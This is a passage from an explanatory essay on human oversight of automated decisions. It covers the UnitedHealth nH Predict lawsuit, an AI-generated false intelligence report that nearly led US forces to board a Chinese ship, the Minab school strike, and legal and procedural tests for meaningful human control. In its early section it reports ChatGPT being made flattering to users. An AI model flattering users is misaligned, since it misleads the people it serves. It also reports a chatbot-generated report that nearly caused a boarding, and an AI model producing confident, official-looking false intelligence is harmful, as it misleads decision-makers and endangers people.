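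Amazon's test was a fair way to settle the dispute because it measured what worried the executive. If he had been right, sales would probably have fallen. Suppose that before the test there was an even chance he was right, and that the feature had a 10% chance of winning if he was right and an 80% chance if he was wrong. The feature's win would then lower the chance that he was right to about 11%.

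OpenAI's A/B test could not settle its dispute in this way, because people like flattery. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the testers had noticed a serious problem with flattery. A good result might be 80% likely if the problem was real and 60% likely if it wasn't, so a good result would raise the chance of a serious problem to 36%. These percentages are invented, but as long as users prefer a flattering model, their approval can't be evidence against flattery. OpenAI should have been slightly more worried after the good result, but it took the result as a reason to stop worrying.

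A company has good reason to ask more of a doubt than of a measurement. Anyone can have a bad feeling, nobody can disprove it, and a company that stopped for every one would launch very little. Senior people's feelings also tend to carry more weight, and Linden's test protected a good idea from a powerful opponent. A company can therefore fairly ask doubters to say what they expect to go wrong, as the Model Behavior team seems to have done, but not to produce results from a test that the company hasn't built. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

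The doubters also could have justified a delay without showing that they were probably right. By the break-even rule for warnings, a 20% chance of being right would have been enough if a bad launch did more than four times as much harm as waiting. OpenAI could have waited a week to test for flattery and then launched the same model. Linden's test was quick and easy to reverse, so Amazon had little reason to delay it. Robodebt's lawyers had the strongest case for a halt, because large expected savings don't make it lawful for a government to carry on.

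In all three failures, the people who decided to continue stood to gain, and others bore much of the harm. Welfare recipients had no say in Robodebt, and ChatGPT's users didn't know that testers had doubts. Zillow's shareholders lost money, and some of its staff lost their jobs. Tom's Guide reports that Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT extremely flattering to keep people using it. No court has yet decided whether that is true. A financial interest is a reason to check a decision more carefully, but it doesn't show that the decision is wrong, since Amazon also stood to profit from Linden's suggestions.

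## When human review counts as control: cases and legal tests

Robodebt did much of its harm because the government had replaced staff checks with a calculation. Requiring a person to approve each decision may not prevent such harm, because people can approve decisions without having much influence over them. People were involved when an American insurer stopped paying for elderly patients' rehabilitation, when US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship and when American missiles hit an Iranian school. Philosophers, courts and legislators have tried to define when human involvement amounts to control.

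### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The plans cover medically necessary nursing and rehabilitation after a serious illness or injury. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients.

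Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His estate leads a lawsuit alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to decide when coverage should end.

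The same newsletter, which is critical of insurers, reports that, according to naviHealth's internal documents, the company wanted in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, she could allow one patient a longer stay only by cutting other stays short. If she knew that a patient lived alone at the top of a steep staircase, acting on that private information could count against her whether the target applied to each stay or to her average.

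UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, reports the company's position that the tool supports care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. The company's February 2026 court brief, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery*, has a section on how care coordinators use the tool. The two sides therefore seem to disagree more about how the estimate affects coverage than about whether anyone consults it. A doctor could sign every denial while the coordinators who prepare the cases work towards the tool's number.

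Social media posts claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", but this figure comes from the lawsuit and covers only denials that patients appealed, which the complaint puts at about 0.2% of the total. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. Patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal, or many of them may have been too ill to do so. Better evidence of a change comes from a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth's staff and procedures could have caused some of that rise.

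The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the lawsuit's seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans. The other two concern UnitedHealth's insurance documents, in which the company promises that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about patients' care. The case therefore depends on whether the company kept that promise, and a court could rule for the patients even if nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

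Patients normally have to go through four levels of appeal before they can sue. The judge waived this requirement because, if the allegations are true, UnitedHealth made it almost impossible to meet. The patients allege that the company sent a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the last level so that no court could review them.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making", as National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports. Lawyers' summaries disagree about whether the order covers staff incentives, which would show how freely employees could depart from the tool's estimate. ArentFox Schiff lists performance reviews and pay data among the documents due, while the National Law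 Review reports that the court refused the request about incentives. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court hasn't yet decided whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone in their position, or whether the tool displaced doctors.

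### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American commanders received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and everything known about it comes from their unnamed sources.

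Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found the error and called off the operation.

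The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Officers trust the standard format because it has usually meant that a trained analyst weighed the evidence, but a chatbot can now produce it in seconds. Having many people read the report doesn't help much. Suppose three officers each have a 70% chance of spotting an error when they look at the manifest themselves. If they check independently, all three miss it about 3% of the time. If they read only the finished report, and it contains no sign of the error, they miss it every time.

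Intelligence officers also made this kind of mistake before they had chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating for *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026) that bad officers have always failed to question where their data came from or explain how uncertain they were. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

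The officials who stopped the boarding had control, at least at the end, because they had the authority to cancel the operation and access to enough of the evidence to find the mistake. It isn't known what made them look again, though it may have been a routine check or luck. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond to questions. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

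### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure. The article relies on unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon investigation that the government hasn't released, and the US has not publicly accepted responsibility.

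The best-established failure is that the targeting data were years out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, an elite Iranian force. Satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a software tool with no connection to the database the military uses to choose targets, the Los Angeles Times reports in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database.

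There is less agreement about Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps commanders plan strikes. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated information, although it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

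*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an earlier CNN report that is hard to reconcile with this account. According to CNN, the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged old intelligence for re-checking, but commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in different software or reached different people. If staff wrongly expected a warning, the military needed to teach them what Maven checks, but such training would have made little difference if commanders had warnings and dismissed them.

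Reviewers also had very little time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school. If a proper check took half an hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in a little over a working week, but one person would need about three months. The officials said it was unclear whether such a check would have caught the error.

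Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They could help because software can compare dates and images without fatigue. But they can only check the data available to them, so they could still miss a remark in an unconnected tool.

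### Responding to reasons

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard for such cases in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
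- *Tracing*: someone can trace the outcome back to at least one person who understands what the system can do, and who knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The "system" here includes people and procedures as well as software, so a human signature is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An automatic brake that stops a train for anyone on the track responds to a reason its designers cared about, even though nobody approves each stop. An officer who approves a target in a few seconds may not make the process respond to any such reason.

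The Minab strike fails the tracking condition. American commanders had a decisive reason not to bomb the building, because it was a school. A simple test is whether changing the relevant fact would have changed the result. The process listed the building as a target when it belonged to the base and still did after it became a school.

Whether the strike meets the tracing condition depends on which account of the alerts is correct. If the people who approved it thought Maven checked the age of its data, they didn't understand the system. The analyst who noticed the changes had no part in the decision, so investigators would have to look higher up, for whoever made Maven central to targeting without making sure staff knew its limits. If commanders saw the alerts and ignored them, they probably understood enough to be held responsible for the result. The strike would then meet the condition,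 which shows that the condition alone doesn't prevent disasters.

The theory also leaves open whose reasons count. A tool that reliably shortened hospital and nursing stays would respond well to an insurer's wish to save money but might respond badly to patients' needs. Someone has to decide which reasons count before anyone can apply the test, and this is often a legislature or a court.

### Laws on automated decisions

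Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. When an exception applies, people can still usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

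In 2018 European data protection authorities advised that a decision can still count as "solely" automated when a person's review is only a token gesture. Under that advice, a company can't get around the rule by paying someone to click "approve" on every output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different evasion, in which one company produces a score and another acts on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA maintained that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the woman might have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could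 say it hadn't made the decision.

The court gave no figure for how strong the reliance has to be. A bank that follows a score in 95% of cases may be deferring to it, or its staff may be checking each case and usually agreeing. Looking at cases where the score is wrong would help show which, since staff who really check should depart from it more often in those cases.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful.

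The same Act permits automated decisions in more circumstances than before, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decisions, let them object and provide a human review on request. So a company that uses a token reviewer usually hasn't broken the law just by automating a decision, but it must provide these safeguards.

### Laws on what reviewers can do

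Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding on welfare, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

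Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that their AI had stopped working. The Article also sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer should catch, so a provider could meet many of its requirements with a good manual and a working stop button.

These duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In general, the first date applies to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and the second applies to AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

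The AI Act excludes military systems. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. It mainly concerns the design, testing and use of weapons. The chatbot in the ship case was an office tool, and people had approved the target in Minab before anyone launched a missile. In both cases, the failure was in the information behind people's judgements.

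The Pentagon has been trying to adopt AI faster. Ynetnews reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff. By early October he had also announced a new command for drones and AI. A person familiar with military policy told CNN that there were still no clear guidelines to ensure that a human in the process would actually prevent civilian deaths.

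Some American states have stricter rules for insurers. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each case individually before an insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on someone else's recommendation. The law specifies who must review a denial, but not how long the review should take. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a lawsuit alleging that a system at another insurer, Cigna, let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Under Arizona's law, a doctor who spent 30 seconds on each file could still claim to have reviewed it individually.

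HB 2175 probably doesn't protect patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. Federal officials have their own rule for these plans. In 2024 they told insurers that software could help predict how long a patient would need care, but that the prediction alone couldn't justify ending that care.

The table shows which facts would matter most if each law applied to nH Predict.

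| Law | Fact that would matter most | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after the SCHUFA judgment | How strongly the people deciding coverage drew on the estimate | The reported 1% target suggests very strongly, if it affected coverage decisions |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether doctors made a real difference to decisions | UnitedHealth maintains that doctors decide; nobody has published how often they departed from the estimate |
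| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether staff had the training and authority to override the estimate | Reported discipline for missing the target would undermine their authority |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Whether a medical director judged each denial independently | The lawsuit alleges that the tool replaced doctors' judgement, and the company denies it |

### The case against relying on reviewers

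Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and the rest emphasise human discretion or require people to play a meaningful part. All 41 rely on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concludes from the research that people can't do so reliably.

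According to Green, an oversight rule then works as a loophole, because a government that might have had to justify or abandon a bad algorithm can adopt it by adding a reviewer. Suppose welfare staff working alone get 8 cases in 100 wrong, and an algorithm gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects two of the algorithm's errors and adds one of her own, which leaves 9, one fewer than the algorithm alone but one more than the staff alone. If the government adopted the algorithm because she would review it, claimants are worse off than before.

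Green's reading of the evidence is too pessimistic for some settings. The endoscopists and the AI tool did better together than either did alone, and the Wisconsin judge's decisions seem to have improved on the risk score in at least some respects. But these results depended on the particular people and tools involved, so they don't support a law that assumes any reviewer is adequate.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can run a trial, instead of on an employee who has two minutes per file. It would be harder for military software, since the armed forces won't publish how they choose targets.

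Requiring a reviewer can also be unfair to the reviewer. Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although the autopilot had suddenly disconnected and they had to fly with unreliable speed readings.

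In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at a phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had asked her to watch the road alone for hours when she seldom had to intervene, and its engineers had set the car's automatic emergency braking to turn off whenever the computer was driving.

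Judges in Kentucky seem to have been able to shift blame the other way, onto the risk tool's recommendation. Status may explain the difference, since a judge who follows official advice has a respectable excuse, while a junior employee who followed a machine may have to explain why she didn't stop it. In the Minab case, Palantir has said that the data were not its responsibility, and officials have said that some staff trusted its software too much. If the final report agrees with the officials, staff could take the blame for a process that gave them little time and didn't show them the 2019 remark.

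### The case for keeping them

A duty to have people decide gives those affected something to enforce. Lokken's estate can still sue because UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that clinicians would make the decisions. If the company had promised only to use a good prediction tool, his family would have had to prove that nH Predict wasn't good, while having almost none of the data.

People also correct many errors on appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those, or over 300,000. Someone reviewing an appeal has more reason to look for a mistake than someone approving a list of outputs, because the patient has already objected, often with new evidence. But about 88% of the refusals went unchallenged, so a right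 of appeal can't replace checks made before a decision takes effect.

Human reviewers sometimes prevent disasters. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack to his superiors. Keating cites him as the kind of person people imagine when they call for a "human in the loop". He was right, but his case doesn't show how many other officers would have passed on the alarm. The officials who cancelled the boarding of the Chinese ship are a more recent example of reviewers preventing a disaster.

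Even a poor reviewer can be worth having when errors are very costly. Suppose a check costs $500 and catches one in ten serious errors, each of which would cost $10 million. The check pays for itself if at least one decision in 2,000 contains a serious error. Green could accept this arithmetic and still object to the law, because nine in ten serious errors would get through. Such a check is worth adding to a system already in use, but it doesn't justify approving a system that would otherwise be too dangerous.

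## Decision procedures that keep people in control

Green proposes that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they use an algorithm. To do that, they need a testable procedure. It has to set out what happens before anyone relies on the model, who decides each case, how staff pass on what they know, and how the organisation will check whether its rules work. Researchers have tested some of these steps on real cases. Support for the others comes mostly from theory, or from hospitals and airlines where staff weren't disagreeing with a model.

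### Before anyone relies on the model

The organisation should start by writing down what it wants, what the model predicts, and how the two differ. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that needs surgery. In the training records, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation. The model therefore predicts what surgeons will do, including any operations that weren't necessary. A doctor who thinks surgeons operate too often needs to know this, because a high score is then only weak evidence that she is wrong. A written objective will leave out anything its writers didn't think of, so managers should ask operators to add to it.

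The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases but staff don't see its predictions. The Toronto team measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to an unobstructed one. The AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original records. In the silent trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed and its AUC was 0.50, no better than random guessing.

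The new patients were younger, and obstructions were more often on the right side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images, the AUC rose to 0.85, and after retraining it was 0.91 in a second silent trial. The doctors had never seen the predictions, so the failure didn't affect anyone's treatment. Even after retraining, only about one in five of the kidneys the model flagged in the second trial had an obstruction, based on its published error rates.

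Other silent trials have found smaller problems. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports that the system did worse when it ran silently for three months on 884 clinical notes than it had on old records. It matched human reviewers on the severity of side effects in 62% of notes. But hospitals run these trials in very different ways and have no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

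A silent trial can't show how staff will react to the advice, so the organisation also needs to compare the model alone, people alone and people with the model, preferably on the same cases. It can ask staff to record their own decisions during the silent trial, then show the advice to some of them at random. Few developers make these comparisons. In a study reported by HealthDay (2026), only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

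The comparison should also count the disputed cases, because they are used to estimate q, the chance that the person is right in a dispute. If people are right in half of 200 disputes, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. With 30 disputes, it is about 18 points, which is usually too wide to justify a rule. Missing outcomes make the estimate even less certain.

### Sending each case to whoever is likely to do better

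A simple deferral rule hands a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that this ignores how accurate the person is. Suppose a model has low confidence on non-pigmented melanomas, which are skin cancers that are hard to recognise, and misses 30% of them, while the doctor misses 40%. Handing these cases to the doctor would lead to more missed cancers. Madras and colleagues instead train the model to minimise the errors of the whole system, including those the person makes after a handover.

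The rule for a case with recorded facts x is to hand it over when

expected loss if the person decides, given x + cost of her time < expected loss if the model decides, given x.

To learn when a model should hand a case to a person, an organisation needs past cases with the recorded facts, the person's decision and the true outcome. It trains the model on the facts and outcomes, and compares the person's decisions with the outcomes to estimate how often she is right on each kind of case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that if all errors are equally bad and consulting her adds no expense, the best rule is to hand over a case when her chance of being right is at least as high as the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer. The organisation doesn't need to know what information she has that the model lacks, as long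 as her record shows which kinds of case she does well on.

Mozannar and Sontag also found that it can be a mistake to train the model first and add the handover rule later. Suppose half of the cases are type A, on which the expert is right 95% of the time, and half are type B, on which she is right 60% of the time. A simple model trained on everything might be right 75% of the time on both. Sending A to the expert and B to the model gives 85% accuracy. If the designers know that the expert will handle A, they can train the model to do well on B alone. If it reaches 90% there, the pair reaches 92.5%. (These figures are invented.)

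Most tests of deferral have used simulated experts, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, some made with AI advice and some without. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI advice 92.3%. Ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone. But when the system could also send a case to a radiologist along with the AI's advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists had to read only 38% of cases.

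One of the best versions made its choice using only the name of the disease. A hospital could write such a rule as a list that assigns each disease to the AI, to radiologists alone or to radiologists with AI advice. The gain is surprisingly large for so simple a rule, and it may be smaller elsewhere. Sun and colleagues had few images and had to combine the radiologists' readings into those of a single average reader. The three-way version also did best on two larger sets of X-rays, but there the researchers had to simulate the readings made with AI advice.

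A person's accuracy also varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper proposes a deferral rule based partly on whether the expert's recent answers were right. In tests with simulated experts, it did better than standard deferral. In a hospital, it may take weeks to find out whether this morning's diagnoses were right, so a rule based on the time of day or hours worked might be more practical.

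Sometimes it is better to find out more before anyone decides. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested language models that could decide a medical case, ask for missing information or hand it to a clinician. The cases were synthetic and had no validated answer for when a handover was appropriate, so the test can't show whether the models handed cases over too often.

These rules depend on the person's past record, usually built up while she handled every kind of case. Once a model takes the easy cases, she may do better because she has more time for each one left, or worse because they are all hard. Staff also need a way to take over a case the model has kept when they know something that isn't in the data, such as the lorries.

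### Advice for people who follow it only sometimes

Designers usually give staff the recommendation that would be best if everyone followed it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested advice designed for people who follow it only when unsure. In the experiment, 1,083 online participants each made hiring decisions about 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants.

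Overall, at least half of type E applicants were good, so the best recommendation by the usual standard was to hire them. But fewer than half of those in sales and communications were good. The "complementary" algorithm therefore recommended rejecting type E, and left participants to hire the engineers anyway. Two other versions gave no recommendation for some types, to make participants use their own knowledge.

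| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive: the best choice from personality type alone | 76.2% |
| Triage: predictive advice, withheld for some types | 78.8% |
| Complementary: the best choice for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
| Complementary triage: complementary advice, withheld for some types | 80.1% |

The last three versions achieved complementarity, since participants using them were right more often than the algorithm alone would have been (76%). A perfectly rational participant would have done best with complementary triage, but real participants did about as well with the simpler complementary version.

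This approach depends on people overriding the advice at the right moments. A new employee who always followed the complementary algorithm would turn away good engineers. The participants had a chart of all the applicants and an explanation of the algorithm, and they could be certain about engineers. Employees rarely have such a clear rule for when to trust themselves, and designers usually won't know what private information employees have. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers study where people go wrong without help and concentrate the advice there.

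Another approach is for the system to point out important facts without recommending a decision. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* compares showing the same few facts in every case with choosing the most informative facts for each case. When someone is estimating house prices, for example, these might be size and age for one house and an unusually large plot for another. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing ten facts for each house cut the loss from wrong estimates by more than half compared with showing the same ten every time.

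The ten chosen facts led to better estimates than all 43 together. This seems possible only because the simulated algorithm already knew the price and could choose facts that would lead a reader towards it. A real algorithm would have only a forecast of the price. The readers were also simulated, and the paper shows that facts selected for readers who consider why the algorithm chose them can badly mislead readers who take them at face value. An organisation should therefore choose a simple selection rule and test it on its own staff.

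### Turning what staff know into data

An operator with private information doesn't always need to override the model, because the organisation can use what she knows as an input. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, studied how to ask for this information. If a company asks the house buyer for a full price forecast, she has to weigh the size, age and recent sales again, which the model does more consistently. They suggest asking her only how much to adjust the model's forecast for facts it lacks. In their experiments with students and online workers, this question led to more accurate predictions.

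Suppose the model forecasts $400,000 and the buyer takes off $40,000 for the lorries. The company looks up her past adjustments and finds that houses she marked down by $40,000 sold for an average of $25,000 less than the model's forecast. It can then lower the forecast to $375,000, which uses her knowledge but corrects for her tendency to exaggerate. The car-parts trial in which staff improved profits by adjusting the software's forecasts suggests that this approach can work in a business.

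But if the buyer finds out that the company discounts her adjustments, she may start doubling them. The method also needs many past adjustments with known results. When several employees keep mentioning the same factor, such as lorries, the company should start recording it for every house.

### A limited number of overrides

A manager can also give each employee a fixed number of overrides, so that she saves them for the cases where they matter most. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how she should spend them. If she has k overrides left, she should use one today only if the gain is larger than

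(value of having k overrides from tomorrow) − (value of having k − 1 overrides from tomorrow).

Suppose a decision-maker has one override left and two days to go, including today. If half of all days offer a gain of 2 and the rest offer nothing, saving the override is worth 1 on average, so she should use it today if she can gain 2. Now suppose 45% of days offer a gain of 1, 5% offer a gain of 31, and the rest offer nothing. Saving the override is then worth 2 on average, so she should pass up a gain of 1 today for the chance of 31 tomorrow. How often she should override depends on whether a few cases are far more important than the rest. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same number doesn't change how often she should do it.

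They compared this theory with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which was scarcer. The caseworkers had no algorithm and no formal limit on their discretion, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it. When more transitional places than usual had recently become free, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter against the usual rule were 19% lower. Departures from the rule were also more common on Mondays than later in the week. This is roughly how people with a limited budget might behave, but a backlog of weekend cases could also explain the higher rate on Mondays.

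The study doesn't test whether an override budget improves decisions. The theory assumes that the employee can see how much she would gain from an override, but at work she might save her overrides for the cases she feels most strongly about. A budget is also dangerous in safety work because a nurse who had used all her overrides couldn't stop a later disaster. It is better suited to decisions that mainly put money at risk, such as setting retail prices.

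### Many can stop, few can force

For dangerous actions, the break-even rule supports letting many people stop the action but very few go ahead with it despite a warning. The main practical difficulty is that people often don't use their right to stop it.

Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, such as when the plane is coming in too fast or too high, but the Flight Safety Foundation estimated in 2017 that crews do so in only about 3% of these cases. Most of the landings they continue end safely, which probably teaches crews that they can ignore the rule.

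*Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) reports a randomised trial in 23 Australian hospitals. In 12 of them, staff could call an emergency team if a patient met certain criteria or if they were seriously worried about one. These staff called for help much more often than staff in the other hospitals, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions was not significantly lower. Making it easier to speak up can therefore produce more warnings without clearly improving results.

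These cases are analogies, because neither the pilots nor the nurses were disputing a model's recommendation. They suggest that a stop rule needs someone with authority to answer each stop quickly, and that staff should face no penalty for a good-faith stop that turns out to be needless. OpenAI's promise that testers' impressions can block a launch is a step in this direction, although its leaders still decide whether to launch.

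### Keeping score of overrides

An override log should record the model's recommendation, the person's decision and the reason, before anyone knows the result. It helps to separate at least three kinds of reason: a fact the model lacks, a different view of facts it already has, and an objection to its objective. The person should also write down what she expects to happen, so a reviewer can later check whether it did.

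The organisation can then work out q for each kind of reason and situation, and restrict the kinds that do badly, as Zalando did when it blocked overrides with poor forecasts. Judging individuals is harder. If a nurse was right in 18 of 30 overrides, her true rate could be from about 40% to 77%. Bail judges' results suggest that skill persists, but detecting it took hundreds of cases per judge. For most employees, a manager should use the average for that kind of override until there is much more data.

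A company can test overrides by following only a random share of them when the stakes are low, as the car-parts retailer did, but for high-stakes decisions it may have to ask independent experts to judge a sample of cases without telling them which recommendations came from the system and which from people. A log of overrides stops being useful if managers use it to punish people, because staff will either stop overriding the system or write down whatever reason is hardest to check.

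Organisations also need to record how the model performs. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems after hospitals began to use them. In one system, the AUC fell only from 0.82 before use to 0.78 after six months, but the stated risks became much less reliable. By a standard reading of the published figures, patients given an 80% risk had an actual risk of about 65%. This matters to any organisation that uses a fixed risk threshold. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, change and retire models in practice.

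### Keeping people practised

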